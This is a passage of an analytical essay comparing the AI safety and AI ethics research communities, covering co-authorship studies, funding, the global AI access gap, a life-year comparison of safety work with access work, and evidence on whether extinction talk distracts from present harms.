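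Some of the keywords could belong on either list. For example, "explainability" is a safety keyword, but ethics researchers have long studied how a bank should explain a refused loan. Many safety researchers work on "AI governance", which is an ethics keyword. In a trial with 225 papers, the keywords also matched many from neither field, so Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. They still used the keywords to sort the remaining papers into the two communities.

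By this method, 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with a deep divide. The 83.1% figure apparently doesn't treat mixed authors as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. If these were the only two groups, 1,000 links within safety would imply about 361 links between the communities and 773 within ethics, so 1,773 of the 2,134 links, or 83.1%, would be within a single community. Links to a third group would lower that figure, so the calculation must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

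The labels also come from the same papers as the links. If an ethicist and an alignment researcher write a paper full of safety terms, the paper moves the ethicist's score towards safety and makes the two look more alike. The count therefore misses some collaboration between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the 5% of authors with the most links appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Their well-known statement of this result is that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are for authors.

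This result is poor evidence that contact between safety and ethics is especially vulnerable to losing a few people. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever they work on.

The chain lengths are also less striking than they first appear. A chain of at most five steps connects 16.9% of the pairs with one researcher from each community, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

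### Four ways of treating the other field

Researchers can discuss another field's ideas without writing papers with anyone in that field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the same 3,555 papers they had used to map each field's topics. They distinguish four ways of responding to the tension between safety and ethics, each with advantages and disadvantages.

| Mode | What researchers do | Possible advantage | Possible cost | Papers |
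|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | Exposes hidden assumptions | Personal attacks and caricature | 32 |
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's arguments alone | More time for concrete work | Misunderstandings last longer | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledge both sets of concerns but keep them apart | Makes broad coalitions easier | Nobody studies how the problems interact | 72 |
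| Critical bridging | State the disagreements and work together on chosen problems | Each field learns from the other | May blur real differences | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, excluding 19 whose full text Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh couldn't obtain. Only 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, though that was over four times the share among safety papers. The quarrels of 2023 were therefore very unlike what researchers in either field normally write.

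A language model gave each paper a score from 1 to 4 for how seriously it discussed the other field, and another for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers counted as disengaged if they scored below 3 on both.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberately refusing to deal with the tension, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from omission. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, as was true of 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. A study of why a robot's camera fails in snow would count as disengaged for not discussing racial bias.

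The counts for the three rare modes are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored 272 of the papers and compared their scores with the model's. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Two people working independently would probably agree less than that. Even so, such errors are unlikely to overturn a majority of 95%.

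### Shared problems

The two fields have more problems in common than readers might guess from the 95.4% figure. Researchers in both study distributional shift, but safety researchers mostly ask whether a model becomes less accurate on unfamiliar data, while ethics researchers mostly ask whether it becomes less fair. Both groups also worry about models that anyone can download. Both now publish papers on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and on ways to make a model forget particular data.

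Other methods appear almost entirely in one field. Ethics researchers invite the people a system affects to help design it, and study unfairness to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Safety researchers trace the parts of a neural network that produce a behaviour, monitor models' written reasoning, and imagine what society might be like after AI matches human abilities.

These differences could be useful. Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors could find bias using the safety field's methods for looking inside models, and that safety researchers could use participatory methods to find out which human values a system should follow. A single test could also check whether a model both resists jailbreaking and treats different groups fairly.

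So far, researchers have connected the fields mostly through questions about values. About 31% of the bridging papers discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attacks, although 20% of the disengaged papers do. Only six of the 163 papers in the three rare modes discuss whether many individually safe systems would be safe together, the problem that worried Critch.

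### Is it a fault to ignore the other field?

The 95.4% figure would be more informative with a baseline for comparison. Researchers who design bridges probably seldom mention flood insurance, and that is not usually called a divide. In a 2023 post quoted by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objected to calling the disagreement a "schism" because the word implies that safety and ethics were once a single field. If they never were, their separation alone is not evidence that something has gone wrong.

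Separation can even be useful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour stronger links between the communities, but they accept that independence preserves a variety of approaches that a forced merger might dilute. Two groups with different assumptions are also less likely to overlook the same thing.

Ignoring the other field is a fault when its findings would change the result. The study of the robot's camera is no worse for leaving out biased hiring. But someone who proposes a filter for toxic language should know that earlier filters harmed speakers of African American English. Neither study selected papers whose subject clearly concerns both fields and counted how many ignore relevant work, so neither can show how much harm disengagement does.

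Contact between the two fields can also cause social friction. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports anecdotes of alignment researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such questions may be normal among alignment researchers, but the attendees felt interrogated. The essay argues that communities understand each other better when some members hold unexpected combinations of views, because those people can vouch for one side to the other. Not all specialists need to become generalists for this, but they do need to know a few people in the other field.

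### What researchers say about working together

For a study published in August 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They mainly wanted to know why these fields do so little research with human participants, but they also asked about collaboration. Technical researchers reported working across disciplines least. Yet researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on how severe four risks were, including biased decisions and human extinction. Several interviewees thought people in the two communities had similar goals and mainly lacked contacts and knowledge of each other's methods.

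This is encouraging for people who want more cooperation, but the sample favours them. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the communities together, so people who think the other field is worthless are less likely to attend. Even attendees had reservations. One interviewee said that the safety groups had "money and presence" there. Another said that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year" and warned against expecting the fields to "flatten their differences completely".

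The interviews also cast doubt on whether people specialise according to comparative advantage. One theoretical researcher avoided studies with human participants because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". A student planned to slip socially minded questions into a doctorate that still looked like ordinary AI research, because the supervisor cared only about improving benchmark scores. Cost also affects what people study. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000.

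In the earlier example, Ben might be much better at interviewing Kazakh patients than at building tests, but build tests anyway because his supervisor respects that work and can afford it. Some of the present division of labour may therefore waste people's abilities. Funding more studies with human participants, or giving students a second supervisor from another discipline, would let more people specialise in what they do relatively well without merging any teams.

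### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a form of cooperation that requires even less of the two communities. They borrow legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same decision without sharing a theory of why it is right. Two judges might both rule that a company unlawfully dismissed a worker, one because she values free speech and the other because he values equality. They can decide the case without settling which value matters more.

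Stix and Maas think that people concerned with AI's present effects and people concerned with its long-term dangers could cooperate on selected policies without merging or giving up their own priorities. For example, both could support a law that lets independent inspectors examine a model before its release. The first group might want inspectors to look for racial bias, and the second for hidden backdoors.

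The disagreement can return once the law is in force. If the inspectors have 100 days for each model, somebody has to decide how many to spend on bias and how many on backdoors. The two groups could set the shares in the law, but then they would have to negotiate priorities after all. Agreement is likely to last longer on measures that need less rationing, such as protecting employees who report dangers of any kind.

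More agreements of this kind are possible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers in the bridging group discussed public oversight with real powers, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did, even though accountability is a central concern of AI ethics. But vague wording can make an agreement look deeper than it is. Both communities might campaign for "transparency" and then split over a proposal that companies publish their models in full. Publishing them would help outsiders look for bias but also let attackers remove the safeguards.

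## Would a safety researcher do more good by working on access?

Even if specialists cooperate, each researcher has to choose a specialty. A researcher with two job offers could spend next year testing whether models cheat or improving how well they handle Kazakh. To compare the two, she needs to know how many people lack useful AI and why, what they would gain from it, how many others already work on each problem, and which obstacles a machine-learning researcher can remove.

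### How large the divide is

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the preliminary report of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product during the quarter, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft's second-quarter figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, with 18.8% for the world, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

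Microsoft starts from data its software collects, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet use and population. The adjustment matters most where people go online mainly by phone, so small differences between countries mean little.

The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use rose by about a quarter in both regions, so the South's rate has stayed at roughly 57% of the North's. If the South keeps gaining just under three percentage points a year, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the North did.

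For many people, then, access work would bring AI some years earlier than it would have come anyway. Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor* describes a UN Development Programme survey in 21 countries that supports this. In the survey, 20% of people had recently used AI for work, health or education, and 66% expected to within a year. They were probably too hopeful, given how slowly Microsoft's figures have risen. Speakers of small languages may also wait far longer than average.

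### Why people go without

Microsoft compares how many people in each region have the things that using AI normally requires.

| Share of the population | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

About one person in nine in the Global South has no electricity. Many more have electricity but no internet. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, are online this year and 2 billion are not. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

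Lack of network coverage is seldom the main reason people are offline. About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so at least 1.7 billion of those offline could in principle connect. Many don't own a phone. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged 10 and over own one, and many of those who do can't afford much data.

A basic mobile data plan is usually considered affordable if it costs no more than 2% of average income. The median price is 1.2% worldwide but 6.1% in the least developed countries, where someone with an income of $1,000 a year would pay about $5 a month. A $20 monthly AI subscription would take another 24% of her income, so in practice she would depend on free versions. Text conversations use little data, but voice and video, which would help people who can't read well, use more.

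People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the UN panel reports that developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. The panel also cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have enough online speakers, data and institutional support for AI to include them meaningfully.

The best evidence that people use AI more when it works better in their language comes from East Asia. According to Microsoft, the share of South Koreans using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better at Korean. Use in Japan rose 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Over several generations of models, the gap between English and Japanese scores on a standard knowledge test had shrunk from 20 percentage points to 9, and on a harder test GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

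This evidence is only suggestive. GPT-5 was better at most things, not only at Korean, and there is no similar country where models improved at everything except the local language. Use grew by about 18% worldwide, but it grew by 26% in El Salvador, where people speak Spanish, a language that models already handled well. It grew by 32% in Mongolia, although Beibitkhan found models markedly less accurate in Mongolian than in English. A country can evidently take up AI quickly without a breakthrough in its language. Japanese and Korean also have abundant text, so the results for them may not carry over to languages that have little.

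A lack of skills is a separate obstacle, because a person can be online and speak a language that AI handles well, yet still not know what to ask or when to distrust the answer. According to the UN panel, about a third of teachers used AI in 2024, and those who didn't most often said they lacked the knowledge and skills.

Computing power matters less for using AI than for building it. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. A farmer can use a chatbot that runs in a distant data centre, but her government then has little practical control over the model's safeguards or how well it fits local conditions. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* advises developing countries to adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages instead of trying to build frontier models. Companies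 also restrict who may use their strongest models.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap each group of causes explains. About 32% of people with basic digital skills in the Global South use AI, compared with 39% in the North. If the South had the same share of digitally skilled people as the North, and 32% of them still used AI, its rate of use would rise from 15.4% to 22.4%, closing 58% of the gap. If the South's share of skilled people stayed the same but 39% of them used AI, the rate would rise to 18.9%, closing 29%.

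On this accounting, electricity, connection and skills explain roughly 60 to 70% of the gap. Language, the price of AI and everything else account for the rest. This split is only approximate, because the figures for connection and skills are older than those for AI use and cover all ages, and because countries with poor connections often have poorly served languages too. Still, it suggests that even perfect language models would leave most of the gap in place.

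Part of the remaining gap in AI use comes from the many people who could use AI but have decided that they don't need it. In the United States, where nearly everyone has electricity and most people speak the language that models handle best, IT之家 puts the rate of use at 33.0%.

### What makes people better off

Raising use is worthwhile only if people benefit from it. In a 2025 experiment in Türkiye, researchers divided nearly a thousand secondary-school students into groups with no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or a tutoring system that gave hints and led them through the reasoning. According to the UN panel, students with the chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. In a later assessment, however, the students who had relied on the chatbot underperformed. The tutor's hints reduced this harm. Measuring only use, or only practice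 scores, would have made the chatbot look like a success.

Health programmes have produced some of the clearest gains. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and helped save thousands of them from blindness. An existing network of clinics treated the people the screening identified. Without those clinics, most of these people would still have gone blind despite a correct diagnosis.

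A crude estimate of the benefit per person uses healthy life-years, which count a year in full health as one and a year with an illness as a fraction of one. Suppose the programme saved the sight of 3,000 people for ten years each, and a year of blindness counts as losing a fifth of a healthy year. The gain is then 6,000 healthy life-years, or 0.01 for each person screened. Only part of that gain is due to AI, because doctors and nurses did much of the work.

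There is less evidence that using local languages improves health. In Rwanda, health workers responded positively to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. Later studies in Kenya found that similar support in English improved patient outcomes, which is stronger evidence than a positive response from staff. An assistant in a national health app was correct in 93% of first assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. That favours local adaptation, though adapting to a country involves more than its language.

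People can also benefit from AI without using it. Early-warning systems combine satellite images, weather and crop data to predict food shortages, so that governments and aid agencies can send cash or food before families start selling their animals. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that households helped this way eat more regularly and have a more varied diet. The families don't need a phone or a model that works in their language. But at least as much of the benefit comes from the money and food as from the forecast.

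These cases are better evidence about well-run programmes than about access in general. The UN panel warns that studies of AI's effects come mostly from rich, English-speaking places, and the successful programmes all had support from clinics, teachers or aid agencies. A researcher who improves a model's Kazakh without arranging such support should expect a smaller benefit than the best of these programmes achieved.

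### People and money on each side

Around 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, forecasting, advocacy and similar tasks. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year over the long run, while the total grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. If the total kept growing at a rate between these two, it would reach 1,300 to 1,550 people in September 2026.

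The real number could be much higher, because these counts omit academics who study safety outside safety organisations. They also depend on the definition of safety. The 1,100 include staff at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study AI's effects on society.

Money has grown faster than staff. The main philanthropic funders gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and was expected to give $250 million in 2026. These figures are rough, partly because some funders give to others, so the same dollar can be counted twice. They also leave out what companies and governments spend on their own safety teams.

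Even so, funding per person has risen from about $500,000 to at least $1.1 million, which suggests that suitable people are now scarcer than money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring in the field, reports that research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate that year, more than the field's whole headcount. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But the field is short of senior researchers who can work independently and supervise the newcomers, as well as research managers, experienced heads of operations and people who can decide on grants.

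If the researcher with two offers is a recent graduate, a safety organisation can probably find someone nearly as good. If she could lead a team, her refusal of the safety job might leave several junior researchers without a supervisor. According to the same review, progress in AI is likely to reduce the demand for junior staff further.

People who work on access are much harder to count, because most of them, such as electricians and schoolteachers, wouldn't describe their work as being about AI. In 2020 the UN's telecommunications agency estimated that connecting everyone to the internet by 2030 would take about $428 billion of investment. Spread over ten years, that is about 24 times what the safety funders expected to give in 2026. An extra million dollars makes little difference at that scale, but it could pay for a lot of Kazakh text.

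Philanthropists give less to work on AI's social effects than to safety. In October 2025 a group of ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects people. That is $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the safety funders gave in 2025. But universities and governments also pay for research on discrimination and employment, so the foundations' budgets don't show how much research is done on these harms. Silva and Oduro counted almost as many ethics papers as safety papers at the main conferences in 2025.

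Some parts of access work are therefore crowded, and others are neglected. Laying internet cables is a large industry, but few people test the medical advice that AI models give in Mongolian.

### What a machine-learning researcher could change

A safety researcher can't do much about electricity or phone ownership. She could help lower the price of access by making models small enough to run on a cheap phone without a data plan, but AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their models cheaper to run. Teachers and librarians are better placed to improve digital skills, although a model that handles speech well would make some of those skills less necessary.

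Language coverage suits her skills much better, at least where there is enough text to retrain a model. The estimate that 1,000 languages have the necessary foundations suggests there are many candidates. For most of the other 6,000, someone must first record speakers and agree with communities on how to use the recordings, and a linguist who knows the people would do that better.

She would also have to consider what companies would do without her. GPT-5 scores well in Japanese without any campaign by access researchers, because Japan is a rich market. Suppose one project would bring good AI to 60 million users of a big language a month earlier than a company would have, and another would bring it to a million users of a small language five years earlier. Both add five million years of use. The small language can be as good a choice as the big one if its speakers would otherwise have waited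 long enough.

In access work, an alignment researcher's skills transfer most directly to evaluation. She knows how to write tasks that a model can't pass by a trick, and how to check whether a high score reflects real ability. Testing a model's medical knowledge in Kazakh requires both skills, plus a doctor and a fluent speaker. Such evaluations can also serve safety in the narrow sense. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little data, and that safeguards may not suit local forms of misuse, such as a scam in an East African language that exploits mobile payments. A researcher who tests whether a model refuses harmful requests in Swahili is therefore working on both access and misuse.

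Other parts of her training would be wasted. Knowing how to trace a deceptive goal inside a neural network won't help her run a trial in a rural clinic. If she expects to stay in access work for five years and needs one of them to learn the field, she loses a fifth of that time.

### A worked comparison

An illustrative calculation can show how large an effect safety work must have to match access work. It counts only people now alive, so it does not depend on how much future generations matter, and it uses the number of people affected instead of a full assessment of scale, neglectedness and tractability.

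Suppose a researcher's year of work brings useful AI to 100,000 people a year earlier than they would otherwise have had it. Suppose also that a year of use is worth 0.01 healthy life-years to each of them, or three to four days of full health, which is about what the crude calculation for eye screening gave. Her year of work then yields 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 healthy life-years.

Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. If each would otherwise have had 35 more healthy years, the loss is 287 billion life-years. A researcher-year on safety therefore does as much good as the year on access if it lowers the chance of extinction by

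1,000 ÷ 287 billion ≈ 3.5 in a billion.

That target sounds easy only because one researcher-year is a small part of a field's work. At the 2025 headcount of 1,100, the field would put in 11,000 researcher-years over ten years. If each researcher-year just broke even with access work, together they would lower the risk by 0.004 percentage points. The effect needed to break even grows in proportion to what access work achieves.

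| People who get AI a year earlier, per researcher-year | Healthy life-years gained | Break-even cut in extinction risk, per researcher-year | Cut needed from 11,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 in a billion | 0.004 percentage points |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 35 in a billion | 0.04 percentage points |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 3.5 in ten million | 0.4 percentage points |

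How plausible those cuts are depends on the size of the risk. Toby Ord's estimate implies roughly a 1% risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next decade. If all of that were extinction risk, the safety field would have to remove 0.4% of it to match the first row and 40% to match the last. If the risk were 0.1%, the field would have to remove 4% of it to match the first row, and even removing all of it wouldn't match the last.

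So the comparison favours safety by a wide margin only for someone who thinks the risk is substantial and access projects are modest in size. To reach ten million people at the Global South's present rate of use, a project would have to serve a language with about 60 million working-age speakers. Companies already have some reason to serve a language of that size, and one researcher would rarely deserve the credit for the result. An ordinary researcher seems more likely to achieve something closer to the first row, though the leader of a project that a national health service adopts might reach the second.

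The estimate of 0.01 is no more certain than the number of people. A farmer who uses a chatbot mainly to write birthday greetings gains much less than that, while a patient who avoids a dangerous dose of medicine may gain decades. The students in Türkiye who learned less with the ordinary chatbot show that the value of a year's use can also be negative.

### The average and the next researcher

Dividing the field's total effect by 11,000 gives an average, but the researcher needs to know what one more person would add. Suppose the first 1,000 researcher-years lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and each doubling of the total after that lowers it by the same amount again. After 8,000 researcher-years the risk has fallen by 0.004 points, an average of 5 in a billion per researcher-year, which is above the break-even figure in the first row. The next 8,000 lower the risk by only 0.001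 points, or 1.25 in a billion each, which is well below that figure. The field as a whole would have done more good than the same effort spent on access, but the next recruit would do more good by working on access.

An additional person can also contribute more than the average. A research manager who makes five unsupervised juniors productive adds more than her own research, so the current shortage of senior people matters to the comparison.

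Replacement has the opposite effect. If the second-best candidate for the alignment job would achieve 90% as much, the researcher adds only the remaining 10% by accepting. The job would have to cut the risk by 35 in a billion for her acceptance to match the first row. This overstates how much replacement reduces her impact, because the second-best candidate would be free to do something else useful. Even so, replacement is a good reason for a junior applicant to give less weight to the total in the extinction column. The access figure already allows for replacement if the 100,000 people would have waited another year without her.

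### When the result reverses

If safety work has no effect on the risk, the 287 billion life-years are irrelevant, and access work does more good by 1,000 life-years per researcher-year. If safety work raises the risk by 3.5 in a billion, the difference is 2,000, because the researcher also avoids doing 1,000 life-years of harm. Some critics think the field has done more harm than good.

Suppose a researcher is unsure how a year of her safety work would affect the risk. She gives a 50% chance that it would lower the risk by 10 in a billion, a 30% chance that it would do nothing and a 20% chance that it would raise the risk by 10 in a billion. On average, it would lower the risk by 3 in a billion, slightly less than it would need to for safety work to match access work. She could therefore believe that safety work is more likely to help than to harm and still find that she would do more good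 by working on access.

Her values can also change the result. If she gives three times the weight to benefits for people who are badly off, safety work has to be three times as effective to match the first row. Counting future generations strongly favors safety work, as does counting catastrophes that kill billions of people without ending humanity. A catastrophe twenty years from now would take fewer years of life from people alive today than one next year, but that changes the figures much less than doubts about whether the work helps.

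She could also measure her results more directly in the language job. With a clinic and a comparison group, she might find out within a couple of years whether better Kazakh improved patients' health. No experiment could detect a change of 3.5 in a billion in the chance of extinction, or even show whether her work had raised or lowered the risk. In the alignment job she would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a company had ever delayed or changed a release because of a test like hers. If nobody at her prospective employer could give her an example, she would have a good reason to look harder at the language job.

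## Does attention to one concern take away from the other?

A researcher who takes the language job can't spend the same hours testing whether models cheat. Some critics of AI safety think that warnings about extinction take attention and money away from the harms AI already causes, even if no researcher changes jobs. Some people in the safety field worry that campaigns against present harms will push catastrophic risk off the agenda.

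### The distraction claim

The claim that attention to future AI risks distracts from present harms became common in the months after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, gave a speech in Berlin in June 2023. According to Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, she suspected an attempt to divert the world from bias, disinformation and surveillance to threats that might never arrive. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said the same month that science-fiction stories distracted people from problems they could start solving immediately. In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones would shift money and legislators' attention.

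Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected to talk of AI doomsday for two reasons. It argued that if governments imagine an all-powerful machine, they race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion, leaving other people out.

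Whittaker's suspicion is partly about motives, but the claim about distraction matters mainly because of its supposed effects. A company could try to distract legislators and fail, and a sincere researcher could distract them by accident.

Talk of extinction distracts from present harms if people would have done more about those harms without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done. Growth in work on discrimination doesn't rule out a distraction, because that work might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

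In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain in unusual detail how one concern would distract from the other. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and funders have only so much money. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so public attention gathers on a few subjects.

Even if attention is limited, whether one concern takes it from the other depends on where the added attention comes from. Suppose a parliamentary committee has 100 hours a year, spends ten of them on AI's present harms, and then decides to spend five on the risk of extinction from AI. If AI still gets only ten hours in total, present harms lose half their time. If every subject gives up the same proportion, present harms lose only half an hour. And if the hearings make members more curious about AI, they might take time from fisheries and spend 15 hours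 on present harms.

The claim that discussing rogue AI distracts from AI's present harms depends on the attention coming mostly from those harms. Richards and colleagues expected some of it to come from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration instead, which would leave more attention for AI's present harms. They also acknowledged that discussing rogue AI could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety.

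### Three experiments on public opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024: one in February with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans.

The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

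Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
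| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Both increases in the first row remained significant after the correction, as did the February increase in the second row.

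Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the corrected threshold, at 5.1%. It didn't recur in June. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall that large. But everyone in the June study was American, so the experiments can't rule out a real effect on the British participants in May.

In the June study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although extinction would affect more people than biased hiring. Perhaps they were rating how seriously they took each scenario rather than how bad it would be.

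The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop worrying about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about attention, because participants didn't have to choose between the two concerns. A participant could rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to pick a topic. Participants also read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

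The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but says the questions about institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention remain open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

News coverage offers some evidence on a larger scale. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified the risks in news articles about AI, apparently counting some articles in several categories. In North America, 50.9% of the coverage dealt with societal risks and 32.9% with legal risks and rights, compared with 6.7% for existential risks. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%. Existential risk clearly does not dominate the news, though these percentages give a front-page interview the same weight as a short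 item on an inside page.

### Laws, searches and grants

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction claim as a formal argument and examined its premises. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the talk and the boom. They also argued that executives dominate policy debates because they are rich and powerful, and that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that wanted less regulation would take a risk by telling the public that its product might kill everyone.

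Their reply on investment is too quick. According to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, the company that released ChatGPT. In this case, worry about catastrophe probably did help speed up AI, though that doesn't show that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on evidence that an AI governance researcher gathered in late 2023. He described himself as closer to the safety camp and thought that none of his five kinds of evidence was conclusive on its own.

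He began with policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and other present concerns. He counted the British government's AI Safety Summit, which concentrated on catastrophic risk, as some evidence on the other side.

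His search data began in January 2022. Google searches for critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru were about as common after the warnings of spring 2023 as before, or more so. He then estimated the effect of interest in extinction on interest in other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. He couldn't distinguish most of the other effects from zero.

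He called this weak evidence because the model probably left out other causes. For example, a lawsuit by artists could raise searches about copyright in a week when nobody was discussing extinction.

Critics of AI companies were also gaining followers on Twitter faster than before. This is weak evidence on whether the two concerns compete for attention, since people can easily follow both Bender and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

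Grants are more informative because money is scarcer. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it added $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $557,000 while both grants ran. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have begun considering the second one before the warnings of that spring.

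His last comparison was with environmentalism. Climate change may attract more attention than air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. That share has fallen over three decades, but not in the poorest countries. It might have fallen faster if campaigners had cared less about the climate. He concluded that the comparison couldn't settle whether attention to one concern takes away from the other.

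President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which ended its provisions on both bias and dangerous models. This gives little support to the idea that one concern had advanced at the other's expense.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches about extinction stayed extremely low despite the open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If so few people were looking up extinction, those searches can't have displaced much else.

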